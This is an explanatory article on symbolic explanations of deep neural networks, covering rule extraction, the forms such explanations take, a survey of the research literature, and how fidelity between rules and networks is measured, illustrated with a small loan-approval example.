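# Symbolic explanations of deep neural networks: the methods, their fidelity and their use in regulation

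## What symbolic explanations are, with a small worked example

A symbolic explanation describes a model's behaviour in rules, decision trees, logical formulas or programs that a person can read. The models that need one are mostly deep neural networks. Anyone with access to such a network can inspect every arithmetic step between a loan application and its refusal, but these multiplications and additions don't give a reason that a person would recognise. A symbolic explanation instead describes the decision with a rule such as "refuse if the applicant has a recent default and less than two years in the job".

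Some writers use the term more broadly. The review *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) applies it to methods that use symbolic knowledge to constrain a network as well as methods that describe one.

### What a deep network computes

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as a step function that gives 1 when the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The units form layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer. The nonlinear function is essential because without it, any number of layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

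The weights come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers, carries the error backwards through the layers and adjusts each weight a little. Nobody picks the weights by hand or attaches a meaning to them. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), written for the French data protection authority, illustrates the difference from a hand-written program with a classifier for photographs of cats and giraffes. A programmer who writes the classifier by hand measures how much of the animal is neck, returns "giraffe" if the share is above 30%, and can defend both the measurement and the threshold. The network that cut the best error rate on the ImageNet image collection by about ten percentage points in 2012 had 60 million parameters and worked from the images themselves,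 without any measurement that a person had chosen.

Stan and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to understand a network by studying its parameters. What the network has learned is spread over many weights. Each layer transforms the output of the last, so a small change in one place can interact with others in complicated ways. Networks also learn shortcuts, which are correlations that predict the answer in the training data but mean nothing to the people concerned.

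Single neurons often do not stand for single concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A symbolic rule about a single neuron would therefore usually not be a rule about a single concept. A likely cause of this mixing is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which it can do if each feature is rare and some interference between them is tolerable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that mixed neurons do not by themselves prove this account. It also reports that features recovered as patterns across many neurons are often much cleaner than the neurons themselves.

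### The loan example

Suppose a lender's model sees three yes-or-no facts about an applicant:

- A = 1 if income is above a threshold
- B = 1 if there is no recent default
- C = 1 if the applicant has been in the job for two years

The model is a single unit with a step function and three binary inputs, A, B and C, so there are eight possible kinds of applicant. It approves an applicant when 2A + 2B + C is at least 3.

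| A (income) | B (no default) | C (two years in job) | 2A + 2B + C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | approve |

The approvals are exactly the rows with two or more ones, so the unit is equivalent to the rule "approve if at least two of the three conditions hold". The equivalence is exact because the rule and the unit agree on all eight possible inputs.

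The three conditions are interchangeable, because swapping any two of them leaves every decision the same. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 2 would give the same table. The weights on their own would have misled a reader, since C has half the weight of A or B, which suggests that time in the job counts half as much as income. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, a unit that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. When C is 0, the unit needs only one of A and B; when C is 1, it needs both. It therefore outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and "not C" are true. This is the loan rule with "not C" in place of C, although the weights are very different from the lender's.

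### The forms an explanation can take

The same eight decisions fit each of the usual symbolic forms.

| Form | The loan unit in that form |
|---|---|
| If-then rules | If A and B, approve. If A and C, approve. If B and C, approve. Otherwise refuse. |
| Decision tree | Test A, then B. If both are 1, approve; if both are 0, refuse; if they differ, test C and approve only if C = 1. |
| Logical formula | (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C), where ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or" |
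| Finite automaton | Three states: none, one, two or more. Read A, B and C in turn and move up one state at each 1, staying put at the top. Approve if the final state is "two or more". |
| Program | count = A + B + C; return count ≥ 2 |

If-then rules are the most familiar form. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists a compact variant, the "m of n" rule, which applies when at least m of n conditions hold. The loan rule is a "2 of 3" rule. Rules can also describe how a network processes text. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model. One example is "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", which means that "English" becomes more likely if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current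 word is "speaks". Other rules make an output less likely, as "Montreal" does for "English" here. About 100 rules of the promoting kind described most of the internal features studied well, though results were worse in later layers.

A decision tree is a set of rules, one for each path from the root to a leaf. Every input follows exactly one path, so the rules cover every input and never conflict. Logical formulas are harder to read, but software can reason with them and prove things about them.

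Automata suit inputs that arrive as sequences. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata from networks that read text one symbol at a time. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. The search for a matching automaton produced no small one that fitted this network, but it soon showed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The test examples had not revealed this error.

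Programs are the most flexible form, and recent work on language models favours them. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had one language model write short Python programs to imitate the attention heads of other models. An attention head is a component that sets how much each word's processing draws on other words. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in three models with these programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. A natural-language description of a head cannot be tested this way because nobody can run it inside the model.

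None of these forms is readable just because it is symbolic. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) observe that an automaton can be too complex to understand, so they look for the smallest set of input characters that accounts for its answer. Even a tiny program can mislead, as a toy example from Stan and colleagues shows. The program adds 2 points for fever and 1 for cough, and returns a positive result at 2 points or more. A patient would reasonably conclude that coughing matters, but the cough line can never change the result. Berkouk and colleagues cite public administrations that calculate benefits with plain rule systems and cannot explain the results, because the code is decades old and each change in the law added another layer.

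### The whole model or one decision

A global explanation describes the whole model, as "at least two of three" does for the loan unit. A local explanation covers a single decision or its surroundings. For an applicant with a good income, no default and a new job (A = 1, B = 1, C = 0), a local explanation would be that the loan was approved because of the income and the clean record, whatever the time in the job. For a refused applicant, it might be a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. An applicant wants a local explanation, while an auditor probably wants a global one. Research on rule extraction has mostly served the auditor, since 78 of the 81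 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues catalogued are global.

Symbolic methods also differ in when they introduce the symbols. Many are applied after training and often fit a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network's answers. Others build the symbols in. Knowledge injection trains the network to follow given rules, for example by penalising violations. A hybrid model computes its output partly through explicit symbolic steps, which its developers can show as the explanation. This is an advantage over a surrogate because the model actually ran those steps, but the explanation covers only the symbolic part of the model. If a neural component first turns a scanned payslip into "A = 1", the rule applied next may be clear, but how the component read the payslip remains opaque.

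### How rules differ from feature scores

The best-known alternative to a symbolic explanation is a list of scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each input feature by its contribution to one prediction. The scores and a base value add up to the model's output. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, and a theorem shows that only one set of scores satisfies certain axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores are unique only once someone has chosen how to define the model's output when some features are missing. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares several such choices.

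In the loan unit, the scores depend on how a missing feature is treated. With approval counted as 1, consider the approved applicant with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. If a missing feature is set to 0, the scores for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If it is averaged over all eight kinds of applicant, equally weighted, they are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. Both sets are correct Shapley values, but the applicant's short time in the job is irrelevant in the first and counts against the applicant in the second. Unlike the rule, neither set shows that income and a clean record are together enough for approval. The practical advantage of scores is that they exist for any model, including models that no short rule describes.

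### What depth adds

One unit can stand in here for a network with binary inputs and step functions throughout, because both map zeros and ones to zeros and ones. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that such a network must represent a logical function, so some formula equals it exactly.

But a deeper network can compute functions that no single unit can. For example, the lender could add two units. One outputs 1 when A + B + C is at least 3, which means the applicant meets all three conditions. The other subtracts this unit's output from that of the original loan unit and approves if the result is at least 1. The network now approves applicants who meet exactly two conditions and refuses those who meet all three. A single unit cannot do this, because it would need three negative weights to accept every pair of conditions and refuse the full set. Applicants with only one condition would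 then score higher than those with two, so the unit would approve them too.

This would be an absurd lending policy, but the old rule would make it hard to notice. "At least two of three" still matches the deeper network on seven of the eight rows, and the row it gets wrong is for the best applicant, whom the network rejects.

With three inputs, anyone can find that row by writing out the table. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, the table has more than a billion rows, and some inputs, such as an income in pounds, are not yes-or-no. Shi and colleagues avoid the table by turning each unit into a small logical circuit and connecting the circuits the way the network connects its units. This made networks with hundreds of yes-or-no inputs manageable. The combined circuit may still be too complex to query quickly, in which case it needs further processing.

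Growth with depth is a serious obstacle for transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rewrite a small transformer as an equivalent program, given a simplifying assumption about one of its operations, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore prune it and accept the result if it gives the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The method produced short programs for models that also handled inputs longer than those in training, but it did not succeed for models that failed on longer inputs. So even for small transformers, the pruned program agrees with the network only to a degree, unlike the exact equality in the loan example.

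### From expert systems to extracted rules

Early AI did not have this problem. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by chaining rules that experts had supplied. One rule, which Confalonieri and colleagues reproduce, concludes with strength 0.6 that an organism is bacteroides if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. A doctor could type "why" to see the goal behind a question from the system, or "how" to see the working that led to a conclusion. But people had to write all the rules, and interest in explanation faded along with expert systems after the mid-1980s. Neural networks learned from examples, which raised the question of how to extract rules from them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988 and find many more papers in the 1990s. One of these methods, Trepan, from 1995, builds a decision tree by querying a trained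 network. The field then shrank, possibly because neural networks had gone out of fashion.

Neural networks became popular again after the ImageNet result of 2012, and demand for explanations followed. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Researchers returned to rule extraction, now for far larger networks.

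MYCIN showed doctors the same rules it used to reach its conclusions. An extracted rule is separate from the model, and the two can disagree, as the lender's deeper network shows. The first question about an extracted rule is therefore how often it gives the same output as the model, which researchers call fidelity, and for whom the outputs differ. The second is whether the rule meets the legal requirement. The European regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and even a rule that matches the model in every case may not provide that.

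## What the research literature contains

Researchers have written hundreds of papers on extracting rules from neural networks or building rules into them. The most recent large survey, by Stan and colleagues, appeared in July 2026 and covers 273 papers from January 2017 to June 2025. It is a good guide to the kinds of method that exist, but it lacks an overall figure for fidelity (how closely the rules match the networks), which would be useful. Its counts also depend heavily on how the team chose the papers.

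### From 50,000 records to 273 papers

Stan and colleagues searched four bibliographic databases for English-language papers that combined a term for symbols or logic, a term for neural networks and a term for explanation. The terms were broad. "Knowledge" counted as a term for symbols or logic, and "network" as a term for neural networks. The search returned 49,836 records, and removing duplicates left 30,117. The team then kept only papers from highly ranked artificial intelligence journals and conferences, which reduced the total to 3,749.

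Nobody assessed all of these. A program sorted them into 58 topics by the similarity of their titles, abstracts and keywords, and then scored each paper within its topic. The score combined centrality, meaning closeness to the middle of the topic, with diversity, meaning distance from the most similar other paper:

score = 0.55 × diversity + 0.45 × centrality

The program selected 535 of the papers, about 15%. The team assessed these and kept 262. During peer review, experts named 11 more that the search or the selection had missed, bringing the total to 273.

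Other researchers can repeat the procedure because the code and settings are public, but the review covers only a sample of the field. Just under half of the 535 papers qualified. If the same share of the other 3,214 would have qualified, the review is missing nearly 1,600 relevant papers, even from the highly ranked venues. This is only a rough estimate, but it means that a method may exist even if the review does not include it.

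The sample also leans towards unusual papers. The chosen papers were more diverse than the rest, which the score made almost inevitable, but no closer to the centre of their topics. If a cluster of papers described near-identical ways to fit a decision tree to a network, the sample would probably under-represent them. Reassuringly, the two groups did not differ significantly in publication year or in how strongly their wording related to symbols, networks and explanation.

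The review team excluded preprint servers. It acknowledges that the venue filter may have removed innovative early work and the language filter may under-represent some research communities. The team reports that a rerun without the venue filter did not change its qualitative conclusions, but gives no counts for the rerun. The 2026 work on transformers by Hayes and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues came too late for the review.

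### Extraction, injection and hybrid models

Stan and colleagues sort the papers into three classes by the point at which symbols come in.

Extraction (79 papers) describes a network that has already been trained, for example by using a surrogate model that imitates its outputs. In the review, the description's predictions must approximate the network's on some distribution of inputs.

Injection (71 papers) brings in the symbols during training. In the standard form, the training algorithm minimises

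L(θ) + λ·L_sym(θ; C)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for its ordinary prediction error, C for the rules and L_sym for how badly the network violates them. The number λ sets how much violations count. A lender could, for example, penalise the model whenever it refuses an applicant who meets all three conditions, which would discourage the perverse policy of the deeper network in the loan example. Other injection methods build the constraint into the network's structure or train the network to imitate a rule-based teacher. A penalty makes violations rarer without ruling them out. The review is not consistent about this. Its conclusion recommends injection for properties that must hold "by construction", while its advice on deployment warns that a penalty alone cannot guarantee them.

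Hybrid models (123 papers) include a symbolic step in the computation itself. For example, a network may extract facts from a payslip, and a rule then determines the decision from those facts.

These definitions are clear, but many papers are hard to classify. The extraction class is wider than its name suggests, because only about 50 of its 79 papers extract rules, trees, formulas or programs. The review cites 22 papers for rules, 13 for decision trees, 9 for programs and logic, and 5 for fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. It cites another 20 for explanations based on ontologies or knowledge graphs, which link named things by named relations, and 11 for rationales in ordinary language. A couple of papers appear twice.

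The written rationales are the most doubtful members of the class, because a sentence that justifies one decision does not usually predict what the network will do with other inputs, and the review's definition of extraction requires such predictions. Stan and colleagues themselves caution that these texts may not reflect the model's internal mechanisms. A rationale may qualify if its author ties it to explicit, testable conditions.

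The review counts concept models as hybrids and cites 13 papers on them. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then works out its answer from them. Calling it a hybrid seems right if a rule leads from the concepts to the answer, but if another set of weights produces the answer, the model has readable inputs to its last step and no symbolic reasoning. The automated search was also poor at finding these papers. Stan and colleagues cite as an example a central 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues, whose database record may have little connection to words like "symbolic", "logic" or "knowledge".

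The team also admits to classification errors. They had classed a method by Van Looveren and Klaise for finding counterfactuals as injection, although it does not inject any rules during training. They corrected this and say that anyone repeating the review should expect similar mistakes. The review's tables of applications cover 34 papers and still put about half of them in a different class from the one they have in the main taxonomy. For example, an image classifier by Padalkar and colleagues is classed as extraction in one place and as a hybrid in the other. The totals of 79, 71 and 123 are therefore approximate, and small differences between them mean little.

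### The trend by year

| Year | Extraction | Injection | Hybrid | Hybrid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 38% |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 33% |
| 2019 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 22% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 50% |
| 2021 | 16 | 5 | 15 | 42% |
| 2022 | 13 | 8 | 18 | 46% |
| 2023 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 44% |
| 2024 | 14 | 12 | 28 | 52% |
| 2025 (to June) | 8 | 11 | 16 | 46% |
| Total | 79 | 71 | 123 | 45% |

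Stan and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of "a marked turn toward hybrids" after 2020. Hybrid papers rose from 46 in 2020–2022 to 69 from 2023 to mid-2025, but the whole sample also grew, so the hybrid share barely changed, from 46% to 47%. Injection's share rose more, from 18% to 29%. Extraction's share fell from 37% to 24%, although the number of extraction papers stayed roughly level, at 37 and then 35.

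The 11 papers that experts added probably raise the share of hybrids, because they filled gaps that included concept models and networks with built-in logic. The effect is small, since even if all 11 were hybrids, the share without them would still be 43%.

### How other surveys divide the field

Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) surveyed four decades of research in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* and found 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods. They ran their queries on five search engines, looked at the first two pages of results for each search, and followed the references in 11 earlier surveys. This search procedure covers older work and does not filter by venue, but it depends on how the search engines rank results and on what the earlier surveys included.

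The two sets of counts are not comparable, even where the numbers look similar. Ciatto and colleagues have no hybrid class. One of their injection strategies builds part of a network so that its structure mirrors given rules, and Stan and colleagues would probably count some of those networks as hybrids. Ciatto and colleagues also include models other than neural networks, such as ensembles of decision trees. About half of their injection methods process symbolic knowledge, for instance by filling gaps in a knowledge graph, and have little to do with explaining a decision.

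Most of the 132 extraction methods they found date from the 1990s to the 2010s, so a review that starts in 2017 misses most of this work. Nearly half of the methods query the model as a black box, and the rest use its internals. Most of the methods produce lists of rules, work on tabular data and explain classifiers. Evidence about extraction therefore comes largely from much simpler problems than those large language models handle.

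Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, reviewed 54 papers from eight leading conferences in 2021 and 2022. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They looked for work on fairness, privacy and safety as well as interpretability, but all but two of the papers were about interpretability. Of the 34 papers that they classified by stage, 24 built the explanation into the model and 8 added it afterwards. This is weak evidence of a turn to hybrids because it follows largely from their criteria, which excluded papers where the symbols were only an output and so would exclude most extraction methods.

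The surveys also differ on whether models with symbolic parts perform well enough to use. Michel--Delétie and Sarker found that many of the papers they reviewed claimed the best results yet on their tasks. Stan and colleagues found that hybrids often match ordinary networks on artificial benchmarks, but that some lose a few points of accuracy on real-world data. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026) argue that these methods are hard to use in practice because complex domains are difficult to fit into predefined rules. They add that the success of neural networks since 2017 has raised doubts about whether these methods can compete, especially for language and images. The more favourable results come from researchers testing their own methods, often against neural networks from several years ago.

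### Evidence about people, policy and fidelity

Stan and colleagues conclude that evaluation practices vary widely, that user studies are scarce, and that only a minority of papers make explicit links to policy or risk controls. They coded every paper for its evaluation method and its relation to governance, but the article gives no counts for user studies or policy links.

The venue filter may have made both kinds of work look rarer than they are, because the review's list of conferences includes none devoted to human–computer interaction or to fairness and accountability, where such papers are likely to appear. But the filter is probably not the whole explanation. Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched the main conference on fairness and accountability and found no paper that met their criteria. They also cite user studies in only five of their 54 papers.

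The shortage of human evaluations extends well beyond symbolic methods. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of explainable-AI papers include evidence from a human evaluation. The study relied on keyword searches, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Nearly half of the papers that directly claimed their explanations worked for people had not tested the claim on anyone.

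Stan and colleagues describe fidelity in words and give no average, range or table of results. They write that rule lists and compact trees for tabular data "often achieve high fidelity" once pruned. For images, the rules either become too numerous to read or cover only part of the model's behaviour. The review therefore doesn't establish whether readable rules usually match what the model does. Its conclusion that symbolic explanations are "governance-ready evidence" rests mostly on how easily people can store, compare and test rules, which helps auditors but doesn't show that the rules describe the model accurately.

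Pooling the fidelity figures would not have been easy, because fidelity depends on the combination of network, data and method. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), for example, compared two extraction methods, AXSGC and LogicXGNN, on networks that classify items by their features and their links to other items. Both methods had the same limit on the depth of their decision trees.

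| Data set | AXSGC: fidelity | AXSGC: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

Fidelity ranges from about 70% to 100% within this one experiment, and on three of the four data sets the longer rule set is less faithful. An auditor would learn very little about the next model from an average of such results.

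In the older survey, Ciatto and colleagues define extraction as producing knowledge that reflects the model "with high fidelity", but they set no threshold and collect no fidelity figures. They expect methods that read a model's internals to be more precise than methods that only query it, but give no measurements. Checking the original results would often be difficult, because they found runnable software for only 27 of the 132 extraction methods, compared with 60 of the 117 injection methods.

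Explanations from models with built-in symbols still need to be checked for fidelity. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, whose sample consists mostly of such models, found that researchers often do not assess how consistent an explanation is with the model's actual decision process. A reader usually has to understand the method in depth to judge this consistency.

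## How closely a rule set matches the network

Fidelity is the probability that a rule set and the network give the same output for an input drawn from a stated distribution. If R is the rule set, f the network and D the distribution, then

fidelity = P(R(x) = f(x)), for x drawn from D

The definition of fidelity should include the distribution D because fidelity can change when D changes, even if the rules and the network stay the same.

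### An imperfect rule for the loan example

The lender's unit approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a good income (A), no recent default (B) and two years in the job (C). Suppose an extraction method returns a simpler surrogate, "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse". It agrees with the unit on six of the eight kinds of applicant, but refuses those with only A and C or only B and C, whom the unit approves.

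Fidelity depends on how common each kind of applicant is. It is 75% if all eight kinds are equally common, and 98% if the two kinds on which the rule set and the network disagree make up 2% of actual applicants.

Fidelity is easy to confuse with three other properties.

| Property | Definition | The loan surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree | 75% if all eight kinds are equally common |
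| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which the rules give the true label | Unknown until the lender sees who repays |
| Soundness | Whenever a rule's conditions hold, the network gives the rule's output | Holds for "if A and B, approve", fails for "otherwise refuse" |
| Coverage | Share of inputs to which at least one rule applies | 25% without the default rule, 100% with it |

Without its default rule, the surrogate would be sound but would cover only a quarter of applicants. Its fidelity would be 25% if uncovered applicants count as disagreements and 100% if they are excluded. A fidelity figure for an incomplete rule set therefore means little unless the researchers state how they counted uncovered cases.

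Adding rules is the other way to remove errors. Adding "approve if A and C" as a second rule raises fidelity to 87.5%, and using all three pairs raises it to 100%. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. A surrogate that covers less of the model can be simpler at the same fidelity.

A high figure may also be trivial. If the network refuses 97% of applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 97%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore compares a surrogate with a reference predictor:

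skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / reference's disagreement)

A surrogate with 98% fidelity would have a skill of only about 0.33 (1 − 2/3) for this lender. Burger defines disagreement as the average squared difference between predicted probabilities. For yes-or-no outputs, this is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the network differ.

### A faithful surrogate can lose what makes the network good

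When a surrogate and a network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than the rate at which they disagree. At 98% fidelity, that is two percentage points. The surrogate may even be more accurate, for example if it rejects applicants whom the network approves and most of them fail to repay. But a network may be only a point or two more accurate than a simple model, and the surrogate can lose that whole advantage in the 2% of cases where it differs from the network.

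Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, looked for this effect in networks that predict a number. The study introduces a linearity score, which measures how well a linear model can imitate the network:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here g is the linear model that comes closest to the network f. A score of 1 means g reproduces the network exactly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always giving the network's average prediction. On each data set, Eshbaugh compared a linear baseline fitted to the data, a network, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a model accounts for.

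| Data | Linearity score | Baseline R² | Network R² | Surrogate R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The synthetic curve, x·sin(x) plus noise, was used to check the score itself. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and the score should be near zero, as it was. The main finding came from the insurance data, where the surrogate tracked the network closely, with a score of 0.92, but predicted actual costs less accurately than both the network and the linear baseline.

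The linear surrogate was almost certain to lose the network's advantage, because the baseline is already the best linear fit to the data. A decision tree might have kept some of it. The drop below the baseline is more surprising. If both linear models use least squares on the same data, the difference between them is the best linear fit to the network's errors. A gap as large as 0.11 suggests that these errors had a strong linear trend, which better training would probably have removed, so the size of the drop may be peculiar to this network.

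In a third experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and tested them on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller at the top, because the network predicted badly there. In the lowest tenth the score fell to 0.289. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network being highly nonlinear in that range, but a narrower spread of predictions would also lower the score, because the formula divides by that spread.

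### The right output for the wrong reason

An applicant with no recent default, a low income and a new job meets only condition B. The network and the surrogate both refuse this applicant, so the case counts towards fidelity. The network would approve the same person after two years in the job, but under the surrogate's rule time in the job makes no difference, so the applicant would wrongly conclude that only a higher income could help.

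A thorough test would reveal this error, because the surrogate gives the wrong output for applicants with B and C. Correlated features can hide such errors. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of two perfectly correlated features. The model uses only the second and the explanation mentions only the first, yet fidelity remains 100% until the model is run on data in which the two features are no longer perfectly correlated.

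Causal faithfulness is stricter than fidelity. It requires the network to reach its output by the steps that the rules describe, so a rule set can agree with the network on every possible input and still not be causally faithful. For example, the rule "Approve if at least two conditions hold" gives the same output as the loan unit for every input, but the unit computes 2A + 2B + C and compares the result with 3 instead of counting conditions. This difference is unlikely to matter to an applicant, who cares about what the network would decide, but it matters to an engineer who wants to change the network's weights.

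Evidence from language models suggests that two models can agree more on their answers than on the reasons for them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one model can stand in for another, using eleven models and a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It compared how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", and how much that changed when a sentence was deleted from the prompt. Across pairs of models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model that the other predicts) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of deletion. The agreement on answers was partly due to both models tending to answer correctly. The gap narrowed among questions with the same true answer, and it reversed when both models answered correctly.

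Similar internal workings were no better as evidence. The open models' attention patterns, which show how heavily a model weighs the other words when it processes each word, agreed closely (median r² of about 0.9) but predicted almost none of the deletion effects. The surrogates in this study were other networks, so the figures do not apply directly to rule sets.

### What a test sample can establish

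If a tester draws n applicants at random and finds no disagreement between the rules and the network, the tester can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is because a true rate of p would produce such a sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A sample of 300 with no disagreements therefore gives a bound of about 1%, and a sample of 3,000 gives about 0.1%. If the rules and the network disagree on 2% of applicants, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

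Fidelity is easier to test than accuracy, because the tester only has to run the network on more inputs and doesn't have to wait for outcomes, such as whether a loan is repaid. But a bound on fidelity calculated from a sample applies only to the population the sample came from, and only if the sampled cases weren't used to build or choose the rules.

Many methods create test inputs by adding random noise to real ones, which can produce impossible records. When Burger did this to five numerical features in US census records, about 73% of the results were physically impossible, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but resampling from real records similar to the original produced no impossible values. Fidelity measured on the noisy inputs would mostly reflect how well the rules match the network on impossible records.

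Outsiders often cannot run the network. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only a sample of people, with the decision and local explanation each received. Each explanation consists of a simple classifier and a region of inputs where it is supposed to match the model. To check one, the auditor needs data on other people in the same region. The number of cases required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region, so if an explanation covers one person in a million, the auditor needs millions of cases.

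The regions can shrink very fast as features are added. In one constructed example with d features, a linear explanation at certain points is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that rule-like explanations can still be audited for tabular data with few features, but they conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model for anything larger.

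### Averages and small groups

Overall fidelity is the average of each group's fidelity, weighted by the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 2% of applicants can lower the total by at most two points, even if the surrogate fails to match the network for every member. The lender's overall fidelity is 98% even though fidelity is zero for the two disputed kinds of applicant.

The group can also be the cases closest to the one being explained. Burger fitted simple surrogates at 50 points near a network's decision boundary. The squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.109 close to the explained point but 0.054 overall, because only 4.3% of the test inputs were close to it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure the share of explanations whose error exceeds a chosen threshold instead of the average error, because the average can be the same for a few terrible explanations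 as for many mediocre ones.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity by race or sex on four data sets. In one, which covered about 20,000 law students, the network predicted who would pass the bar exam. For the racial group with the worst result, a decision-tree surrogate was 11.5 percentage points less faithful than its average. For LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each case, the shortfall was 21.4 points. The gaps were much smaller on the intensive-care and reoffending data, where no group fell more than about 1.2 points below average for any surrogate of the network.

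The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. On census income data, LIME's fidelity was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 6.9 points below the overall average. The sex with lower fidelity must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the sample.

Some remedies helped more than others. Giving the tree equal numbers of examples from each group made little difference on most data sets. A version of LIME that put more weight on its mistakes narrowed the gaps on three data sets to one or two points. On the law-school data, training the network to treat the groups more equally cut the tree's average gap between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained the network to near full parity, however, it predicted a pass for more than 99% of students.

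### Drift

A recession could produce more applicants who have a good income and a steady job but also a recent default. If these applicants, on whom the rules and the network disagree, rise from 2% to 10% of the total, fidelity drops from 98% to 90%, even though the rules and the network haven't changed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how much fidelity drops when explanations built on one population are tested on another, such as patients from a different county. Fidelity fell by 21–23% for rule sets from a method called MUSE and by 13–19% for LIME and SHAP. The team's own method chooses the explanation that performs best under the worst of a set of population shifts that users specify in advance, so it protects only against shifts like those. Its fidelity fell by at most 7%, and it did at least as well as the others on the original population.

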